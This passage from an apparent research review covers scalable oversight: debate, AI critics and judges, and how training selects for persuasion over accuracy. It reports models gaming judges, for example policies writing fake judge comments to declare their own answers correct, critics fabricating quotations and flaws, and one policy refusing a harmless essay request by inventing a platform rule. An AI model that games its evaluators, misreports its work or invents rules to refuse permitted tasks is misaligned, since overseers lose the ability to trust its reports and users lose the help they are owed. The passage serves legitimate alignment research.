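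Other researchers later inspected the code and questioned how realistic the experiment was. On the story questions, the reward model saw the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, but never the story, so it had no way to recognise the right answer. The policy saw only the beginning of the story, which the researchers estimated was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

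The study's critics reran one version of the story experiment with the full text, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%, and they found no reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, although they noted that the original setup had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. The original team replied that they had deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate weak supervision, because people with limited time cannot read long articles to check every answer.

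The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which the reward model usually sees the relevant material. It is closer to the case where an evaluator cannot check anything important. Even there, the result did not hold up when the critics cut the stories again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance and the hacking did not return. This is roughly what we would expect if the acceptance gap were near zero, because training would then push accuracy neither up nor down.

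### Judges that score plausibility

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a clearer demonstration, with AI judges and no critic. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems in a restricted format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The same model then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and training made it more likely to give the answers it had accepted and less likely to give those it had rejected. Zhou used a hidden answer key only to measure the results.

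Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to about 91%. These answers were shorter than before and neatly presented, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the key, the judge's pass rate did not inflate in this way and accuracy rose slightly, so the judge's reward caused the problem.

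Zhou then showed the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Acceptance gap, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

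The errors fooled models from other companies and a larger model from the same family. Requiring three judges to agree helped less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent, because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. Training the policy with their unanimous verdict as the reward increased the three judges' acceptance of its wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in that reward was also fooled more often.

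The damage depended on how often the policy was wrong. Only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted, so the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its accuracy was 84%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 0.09. Low accuracy did not always lead to inflation. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, inflation appeared in three of five runs. The danger is greatest for policies working at the edge of their ability, where developers also have most reason to want a critic's help.

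### Why the judge has to be able to solve the problem

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem independently before scoring the policy's answer, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. This fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and could accept only a match. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. Withholding that answer until the judge had finished worked equally well, and the judge then accepted 97% of correct answers, for an acceptance gap of 0.96.

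A judge that commits to its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, so if it works independently, its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its error rate. The judge here could solve 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%. Its false acceptance rate under the first instruction was 71.9%, far above this limit, so it must have been relying on the answer it was shown.

Zhou also rewarded the policy according to the verdict of a judge that had not seen the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, so training no longer rewarded convincing errors, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

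The ceiling offers little protection when the judge cannot solve the problem. A judge that solves 10% of problems may accept up to 90% of wrong answers without exceeding it. In practice, wrong answers vary so much that they will often fail to match, but so will sound answers. If the judge is right on only 10% of the problems that the policy gets right, it will accept only 10% of the policy's sound answers, so the acceptance gap cannot be more than 0.1.

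Zhou found such a threshold on programming problems. Judges chose the best of 16 candidate programs, and Zhou measured how much more often they accepted their choice than it actually worked. When judges committed to their own solution first, this excess fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

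These results do not involve a weak judge supervising a stronger policy. In the main experiment, the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the policy, restricted by its format, could solve about 20%. If the policy were stronger than the judge, it would lose reward whenever it was right and the judge was wrong, so it would learn to reproduce the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues describe a related difficulty in debates about final answers. A judge who confirms a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the problem, because the final answer could be correct despite the flaw.

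The method also requires a final answer that the judge can match exactly. The mathematician with one afternoon cannot write her own 60-page proof before reading the policy's. Even if she could, her proof would probably take a different route, so she would learn little from comparing the two about whether the constant in Lemma 7 is fixed.

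## How selection comes to favour persuasion over accuracy

An evaluator who cannot check an objection may still find it convincing, perhaps because it is specific, clearly written or confidently worded. Persuasiveness here means how convincing she finds an objection when she checks none of it. Training on her verdicts selects for both truth and persuasiveness, and the less she can check, the more it favours persuasiveness.

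### Choosing the best of 16 critiques

The simplest kind of selection involves no training. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that an AI system can write many candidate responses and keep the most persuasive, as a politician might choose from several speechwriters' drafts.

Let T be the accuracy of a critique, such as the share of its claims that are true, and P its persuasiveness. Measure both in standard deviations from the average of what the critic writes. Suppose the evaluator's score is

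score = a × T + b × P

where a is the weight she gives to truth and b the weight she gives to persuasiveness. The critic writes n critiques and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If T and P follow a joint normal distribution and the critiques are independent of each other, the expected accuracy of the one the developer keeps is

expected T = k × (a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ)

ρ is the correlation between accuracy and persuasiveness, and k is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.77 for n = 16). The fraction is the correlation between accuracy and the score.

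As a falls to zero, the fraction becomes ρ, so truth improves only through its correlation with persuasiveness. Choosing the most persuasive of 16 critiques then raises persuasiveness by 1.77 standard deviations. It raises accuracy by 0.53 if the correlation is 0.3, and by nothing if the correlation is zero. The table gives the expected gain in accuracy for other cases, with b fixed at 1:

| Weight on truth (a) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.3 |
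|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |

Selecting for persuasion is not always harmful. If the correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy is 0.3, an evaluator who checks nothing still chooses better critiques than she would at random. But if real flaws are harder to explain than invented ones, the correlation may be negative, and she can then do worse than random even if she checks a little.

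The assumptions are only roughly true of real critiques. A share of true claims can't exceed 100%, and 16 critiques from one model often repeat the same objection, which reduces the effective number of draws. The correlation may also hold for ordinary critiques but fail among the most persuasive ones.

### Why more training may weaken the correlation

If persuasiveness and accuracy have a correlation of 0.3, persuasiveness can be written as 0.3T + 0.95R, where T is accuracy and R is everything persuasive that is unrelated to accuracy, such as tone or layout. Choosing the most persuasive of 16 critiques raises R by about 1.68 standard deviations, more than three times as much as it raises T.

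Training repeats this selection many times, starting from a changed critic each time. The critic's ability to find real flaws limits how far accuracy can rise, but style has no such limit. Suppose the critic already reports most of the flaws it can find, so its critiques vary half as much in accuracy as before, while R varies as much as it did. The correlation falls from 0.3 to about 0.16, and choosing the best of 16 now adds only 0.14 of the original standard deviations to accuracy. These numbers are hypothetical, but Kenton and colleagues saw a model arguing before a weakened judge turn to bold type, capital letters and accusations.

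### Few real flaws and many possible inventions

An answer may have only one or two real flaws, but a critic can invent any number of false ones. The most persuasive of 100 randomly invented flaws is about 2.5 standard deviations more persuasive than the average one. If a single real flaw is no more persuasive on average than the invented ones, it has a 1 in 101 chance of being the most persuasive.

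If the evaluator can partly check a real flaw, the flaw gains an advantage. With an advantage of one standard deviation, it beats all 100 invented flaws about 8% of the time. With two standard deviations, it does so about 32% of the time, and it needs about 2.5 for an even chance.

However, the required head start grows slowly with the number of inventions. The best of 1,000 inventions lies about 3.2 standard deviations above average, only 0.7 more than the best of 100. When there are many inventions, some will easily get past a weak check, but a check that rejects every invention works however many there are.

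The critic's 100 inventions can be spread across many answers. During training it tries many kinds of objection, and the algorithm reinforces the kinds that succeed. Slight variations on one objection add less than different objections do, as in the best-of-16 case. Even so, an invented objection that reaches the evaluator late in training probably belongs to a type that beat many others. The Lemma 7 objection has to describe the real flaw, even if that flaw is awkward to explain, while a critic inventing a flaw can choose whichever lemma makes the best story.

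### The argument that lying is harder than refuting a lie

These calculations assume that an objection's persuasiveness is fixed once the critic writes it. If the policy can reply, an invented objection may look much less convincing by the time the evaluator decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) builds its proposal on this possibility. Two models each give an answer, then take turns making statements to a human judge, each trying to win. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

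If they are right, the large supply of invented flaws does little harm. An opponent can expose an invented flaw by finding one contradiction between it and the facts. Even the most persuasive of 100 invented flaws would lose once the opponent had replied, so selecting for persuasiveness would also select for truth.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate over how many prime numbers there are below a large limit. One debater, Alice, states the total for the whole range and for its lower half, which together imply a figure for the upper half. If the overall total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, this takes about 100 halvings, although nobody could count all the primes in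 the range.

The proposal also doesn't force either debater to lie, since both can give the same answer, and the judge can penalise a debater whose statements turn out to be misleading. When an answer is sound, however, a critic that must object to every answer has to invent a flaw, and a critic rewarded only for successful objections can earn reward only by convincing the evaluator that an invented flaw is real.

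Irving and colleagues say that whether their claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They tested it with images of handwritten digits. Two game-playing programs saw the whole image, and each argued for a different digit, one of which was correct. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest one did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

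The liars succeeded mostly on a few digits, and found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest side could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it.

They also say that debate works only if the evidence debaters reveal cannot be a lie. Two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises a similar concern that, on questions such as which immigration policy is better, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

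A refutation may also exist that no one can find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a false step so well that the opponent can only guess where it is. A critic might support an invented flaw with forty small claims about the proof. The policy could have good reason to think the conclusion was false and still be unable to tell the evaluator which claim to check.

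Irving and colleagues proposed that a debater caught in a lie should lose automatically. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that under this rule the best strategy is never to lie, if lies are easier to refute than the truth. But the evaluator can apply the rule only when she can tell that a debater has lied.

### Persuasive debaters and more accurate judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best early evidence for the optimistic view. Two language models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. After three rounds, a judge who hadn't read the story chose between the answers. In the consultancy condition, a single model argued for an answer that was correct half the time, and the judge could question the model.

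The team made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The rating model hadn't seen the story either, so this was very close to the selection in the calculation above. With the best of 16 arguments from GPT-4-Turbo, judges chose the correct answer this often:

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
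|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

As selection made debaters more persuasive, the language-model judge became more accurate. Selection helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer. The same procedure had the opposite effect on consultants, who argued without an opponent. It made those with wrong answers relatively more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy fell.

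This favours giving the policy a chance to reply to the critic, but it doesn't show that two debaters always help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that in earlier experiments with questions from the same collection, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

### Why the quotations mattered

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore partly selected for real evidence, because the judge could recognise it.

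Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate, in both debate and consultancy, when debaters could argue but not quote. Judges who saw only quotations were more accurate than those who also read arguments. Free argument evidently gave the wrong side more room to mislead. The researchers acknowledge that without trusted quotations, a debater could invent another version of the story and the judge would have no way to tell.

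The judges in this experiment lacked information, though a language-model judge could be as capable as the debaters. Quotations gave the judges the information they lacked. The mathematician with one afternoon, however, already has all 60 pages of the proof and can look up any passage the critic quotes. She can confirm that section 4 contains a definition and still not know whether the set it defines includes its boundary. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates about mathematics may need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations.

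Two other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. Language-model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so the team limited each debater to 150 words per round. The debaters had also received ordinary training that encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work with deceptive models.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests another reason truth might have an advantage. If its finding extends to critics, an objection that the critic knows is invented will tend to be less convincing than a sincere one. This disadvantage would not apply to a critic that sincerely believes in a flaw that isn't there.

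Human judges may also do worse when a debater exploits their weaknesses. Khan's judges gave useful confidence ratings. In debates where they could not ask questions, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions debated, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested judges in debates that used cognitive biases to mislead them. Of 297 judges, 86 reported high confidence, but fewer than half of them were right. Judges who knew the bias by name were no better at resisting it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the objections she feels surest about are true.

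### Selecting for persuasion in political conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) directly tested how selecting replies for persuasiveness affects accuracy. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion on a political issue. At each turn, the AI system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. They then used another model to fact-check the claims, and professional fact-checkers validated a sample of its ratings.

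With open-source Llama models, selection increased the shift in people's opinions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This suggests that persuasiveness and accuracy were slightly negatively correlated. The effect was small, and selection made less difference to the persuasiveness of commercial models.

Telling models to persuade with facts and evidence, the most effective of the eight instructions tested, caused a larger drop in accuracy. With this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. By these figures, the number of true claims roughly doubled, while the number of false ones rose about fourfold.

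The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones added to persuasion, and they suggest that inaccuracy may be a by-product of making more claims. A critic that gets more reward by making more claims could come to invent flaws in the same way.

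*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. AI systems held to similar lengths and speeds did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

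The number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With only 13 conditions, the difference between these figures is weak evidence by itself. But people also had little sense of when they were hearing false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

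This is a reason to limit the length and number of objections when training critics, as Khan and colleagues did with arguments. A limit removes one way for a critic to win without being right, though it doesn't help the evaluator recognise a false objection.

Neither study tested claims about flaws. Participants gave opinions on political issues, which usually had no correct answer, and nobody argued the other side. The conversations typically lasted about ten minutes or a little longer, and participants had no particular reason to check anything. A specialist paid to judge objections would probably notice more errors, at least among the claims she could check.

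### Policies that learned to fool reasoning judges

A better judge might solve the problem by putting more weight on truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that scored immediately with judges that reasoned first. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard. It supplied the scores used to train the smaller judges, and later graded the policies those judges had trained.

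Policies trained with the immediate judges eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge while their gold-standard grades fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the better reasoning judges, the gold-standard grades rose too, but the team no longer saw this as success after reading the answers.

One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests. Asked for a 350-word essay about personal habits, it claimed that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then marked the response as finished, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. The gold-standard judge accepted this, even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also scored 89.6% on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5. The errors in Zhou's experiments also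 fooled judges that were not used in training.

The made-up rule resembles a claim about an invented flaw because it is specific, it appears to settle the matter, and no tool marks it as unverified. The policy's grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, so a shorter experiment could have missed the strategy.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, a reasoning judge scored 89.3 and an immediate judge given detailed grading criteria scored 89.7. Yet gold-standard scores fell for the policies trained with the immediate judge and rose for those trained with the reasoning judge. A test on existing answers can't include strategies that the policy hasn't yet discovered.

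Liu and colleagues trained policies and used no critics or human judges. A person reading the essay request would have seen at once that the refusal was absurd, but the judges missed it. The experiment shows that selection can favour outputs that exploit a judge's blind spots, even on points that are quite easy for a human to check. It doesn't measure how a careful evaluator would respond to an objection like the one to Lemma 19.

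## What happened when critics were trained against weaker judges

Liu and colleagues' policies learned to exploit their judges with no critic involved. Three experiments from 2026 added a critic. Two used reinforcement learning to reward the critic for persuading a weaker AI judge that an answer was wrong, while the third selected persuasive critiques without training any model. All three used tasks with known answers. The debate rewards never depended on those answers, so the researchers could use the answers to check whether the policy was really improving.

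### Harsh critiques of correct solutions

The smaller of the two training experiments used difficult competition problems from MATH. Qwen3-30B-A3B was both the policy and the critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the short version, the policy wrote a solution, the critic attacked it and the judge decided. In the long version, the policy could reply to the attack before the critic made a final argument. The researchers also trained one policy that faced the judge without a critic and another that was rewarded for matching the true answers. They reported one run of each, all with a single random seed.

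With the Llama judge, the policy's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. Both versions with a critic did better than the run without one and worse than the run with true answers, as the researchers had hoped.

The judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of the long version, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or not a proof at all. In the long version, the critic also learned to agree with the policy in its first message and attack the solution in its last, when the policy could no longer reply. Using the Qwen model itself as a stronger judge slowed this but did not prevent it, even though that judge had classified solutions almost perfectly at the start.

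The researchers blamed the game's rules, under which the critic always gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, had no incentive to be honest, and always spoke last. They suggested penalising the critic heavily when the policy could show that an objection was spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether these changes would solve the problem or only lead to subtler versions of it.

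### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

A policy can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct answers, because the training algorithm compares answers to the same question with each other. In this experiment, the policy and critic debated each question eight times per training step. The algorithm then made solutions more likely if their reward was above the average for the eight, and less likely if it was below.

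As in the earlier calculation, correct answers earn S on average, wrong ones earn F, and the average over all answers is F + x(S − F), where x is the share that are correct. Subtracting that average leaves:

correct answer: S − [F + x(S − F)] = (1 − x)(S − F)

wrong answer: F − [F + x(S − F)] = −x(S − F)

For a given x, what the policy learns depends only on the acceptance gap, S − F. If the critic's rhetoric lowers both acceptance rates, S and F, by 0.3, the gap stays the same and the policy learns exactly as before.

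Harsh rhetoric probably doesn't lower both rates by the same amount. Suppose instead that it makes the judge reject 60% of the answers it would otherwise have accepted, whether they are correct or not. With made-up starting rates and 60% of answers correct, this happens:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 36% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 16% |
| Verdicts that are right | 78% | 55% |
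| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Correct answer, relative to the average | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Wrong answer, relative to the average | −0.30 | −0.12 |

The judge is now right only slightly more often than a coin toss, but training still favours correct answers 40% as strongly as it did originally.

This cannot continue indefinitely. If the judge accepts only 5% of answers, about two-thirds of groups of eight will contain no accepted answer and so give the policy no training signal. The gap can also become negative if the critic's rhetoric works better against correct answers than against wrong ones.

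The rise in accuracy suggests that the gap stayed positive in the Qwen debate experiment, but it may have had other causes. The researchers limited each piece of writing, including the policy's private reasoning, to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues argue that the policy had already largely mastered these problems and that the limit weakened it artificially. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the policy learning to fit its solutions within the limit. The researchers also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison between runs, partly because they had refined the prompts for debate more than those for the policy working alone.

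### A larger experiment at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable policy on problems it had not yet mastered. The policy started as a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The policy's accuracy began slightly below the judge's, which was about two-thirds, and soon exceeded it.

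The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the policy, the policy earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the main experiment, the critic wrote one objection of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward for exceeding the limit. The team then measured peak accuracy on problems left out of training:

| Source of the policy's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
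|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 3 | 0.726 |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 4 | 0.747 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.773 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. That percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with true answers and on a total difference of less than five points. The team calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is too high because the calculation treats several solutions to one problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

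Kenton and colleagues focus more on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and so did the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts matched the truth. The policy had learned to write comments as if it were the judge or the absent critic, declaring its own solution correct. About 90% of solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

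With a critic, the policy did not learn these tricks, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Its accuracy stayed close to the peak. This would be valuable to a developer who cannot tell when to stop training because they have no known answers to check against.

Part of debate's advantage may come from slower training. To keep debate stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. A policy that learns more slowly also takes longer to discover tricks. Slower training probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since debate also reached a higher peak. When the team matched policies and critics from different stages of training against each other, neither side improved consistently after about 40% of the run.

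The policy also learned the judge's weaknesses more easily than it learned mathematics. When it trained on true answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was far smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while each question tends to need its own mathematics. The policy may therefore learn a trick on a few problems and quickly apply it to the rest.

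### Word limits and the quality of objections

Word limits may be one reason the critics in the two experiments behaved differently. In DeepMind's early runs, which had no limit, the critic overpowered its judge by writing more and more. With a limit, the critic still had an incentive to attack everything but had less room to overwhelm the judge. The DeepMind team now expects debate training to produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players.

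The critic relied on two kinds of objection. It pointed to steps that the policy had skipped or failed to justify, and it found fault with the wording of the question, for example by asking whether the numbers were real or complex. The quibbles won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Two published debates show how the judge told a real flaw from an invented one. In one, the policy had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that added up to 8. Its answer assumed that one of them could be about 3.62. The critic objected that no permitted numbers give this value, because the relevant cubic equation would then have only one real solution instead of three. The judge worked through the algebra and confirmed that the critic was right.

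In the other debate, the policy had correctly found the two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge reworked that case, found no contradiction and accepted the solution.

In both critiques, the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. The critiques were similar in length and equally confident, so their wording didn't help the judge much. The judge reached the right verdict because it could do the algebra. The mathematician reading about Lemma 7 and Lemma 19 can't settle either objection this way.

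### When instructions conflict with rewards

The phrase came from a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and warned it that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. Kenton and colleagues also tried a nearly opposite prompt, in which they asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic not to suggest that a solution was correct even if it found no mistake. By the end of training, both prompts had produced the same nitpicking critic.

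The team also instructed some policies to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. At first the policies followed this instruction, though sometimes clumsily, as when one wrote in text the judge could read that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. But wrong answers lost more often than correct ones, so the policies learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Their accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as that of policies with ordinary instructions.

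The critic described earlier, which the team had told to mislead a weakened judge, still did so after training because deception won debates. The policy had also been told to deceive, but training overrode that instruction because deception made it lose. Telling a critic to be honest therefore offers little protection if false objections earn more reward.

Rewarding honesty directly was not a quick solution either, because the critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues point out that this critic had to defend correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones. They think convincing a judge of the truth is considerably harder than exploiting its blind spots.

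### Fabricated quotations and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when a judge can check less. They stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, after which it could rarely solve a problem itself.

The critic began to bluff, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic regularly invented quotations from the policy's solution or claimed that the policy had misread the question when it hadn't. Its valid objections were almost always about simple copying mistakes.

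Letting the policy rebut the critic kept the weaker judge's verdicts more accurate for longer, and the policy became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In one published debate, the critic named no error but urged the judge to look very carefully at a derivative. The policy replied that the derivative was standard and explained what it showed, and the judge accepted the correct solution. The team had found no benefit from a rebuttal with the normal judge, since its verdicts were already staying accurate without one.

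This somewhat supports Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But an invented quotation is especially easy to refute, because the judge can check it against the policy's solution. The capital letters and accusations mentioned earlier also appeared in the policy's rebuttals, so these were not always carefully argued.

The order of speeches may also matter. In the long version of the Qwen debate experiment, the policy could reply but the critic spoke last, and the judge's verdicts still deteriorated. The experiments used different models, judges and length limits, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the order.

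### Selecting critiques without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, examined the same questions in 2026 without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged every combination by giving a probability that the solution was correct.

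The group could then calculate what would happen if the policy submitted the best of n solutions in the judge's eyes. Rank the 50 solutions from 1 for the worst score to 50 for the best. If the policy draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest-ranked, it submits the solution ranked k with probability

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

The top solution has a 2% chance when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The same calculation applies to the critic, except that it keeps the critique that lowers the judge's score most. This is the kind of selection modelled in the last section, but it now applies to both sides, and the group could vary how strong the selection was on each.

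The main test covered 28 questions, including programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. Without a critic, choosing solutions more selectively raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points, but on the programming problems it lowered accuracy while the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reduced this loss, even when the critiques were not specially selected. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs.

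The effect varied between questions. Selecting critiques did improve accuracy on five of the ten programming problems, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to the critic's ability to find counterexamples. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In one critique, the critic tested several small networks and concluded that the formula happened to match each of them, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic used a network with a centre and two outer points. It said that the right answer was 4 while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

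The formula does fail on that network, but the right answer is 5, because it takes one step to get from the centre to an outer point and four more on average to reach the other. The weaker critique had considered the same network and arrived at 6. So the critique that completely convinced the judge was right that the program was wrong, but made a mistake in its own calculation. The judge, which had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, did not notice.

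On another problem, even the strongest critiques included no input that made a faulty program fail, and selecting critiques lowered accuracy. A critic that can't demonstrate a flaw has to rely on argument, and the most persuasive argument isn't necessarily the one against the worst solution.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment found no significant overall benefit from strengthening the critic and concluded that a prompted critic is enough for most of its questions. This agrees with the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, in which untrained critics helped several judges and most of the benefit came from the critics' opening messages. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the policy is essential. In their preliminary runs, policies trained against a fixed critic did no better than policies trained without one, and sometimes did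 worse.

Whether a critic needs training affects how many invented flaws developers should expect. Training rewards a critic for every false objection that the judge accepts, while a fixed critic cannot adapt to the judge's weaknesses. If a fixed critic worked as well, developers could avoid much of the problem by leaving it untrained. It might still invent flaws, for example if its prompt, like Arcadia's, forbade it to concede that a program was correct.

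Both findings could be right, because the policies faced very different amounts of pressure. Over a long training run, a policy can learn which errors a fixed critic overlooks and repeat them on thousands of problems. Choosing among 50 existing solutions to one question cannot teach a policy to do this. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and suggests that a stronger critic may help only after the policy starts to exploit the ordinary one.

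The two fixed critics may also have differed in the quality of their feedback. Arcadia scored each solution by averaging the judge's response to all 50 ordinary critiques, so one poor critique had little effect. A follow-up analysis found that this averaging produced most of the benefit of extra critiques. Choosing the harshest critiques added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. During training, a critic usually gets one attempt at each solution, so its reward is noisier, although some of the noise averages out over many updates.

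Neither side has strong evidence. Arcadia used few questions, and its estimates became less precise as selection became stronger, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Its critics also had no private reasoning, so the judge often saw them raise a supposed flaw, work out that it wasn't one, and try another. This may have made the judge distrust a real flaw when they found it. DeepMind's result came from preliminary runs that it describes only briefly. The Qwen debate experiment had no fixed critic for comparison.

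A direct test would train the same policy twice with the same judge and length limits, once with a fixed critic and once with a trained one, and continue both runs well past the point where accuracy peaks. For now, training the critic seems most likely to help in long runs, where the policy has time to adapt to a fixed critic, but those runs also give a trained critic the most time to learn which invented flaws the judge accepts.

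### How far the results carry over

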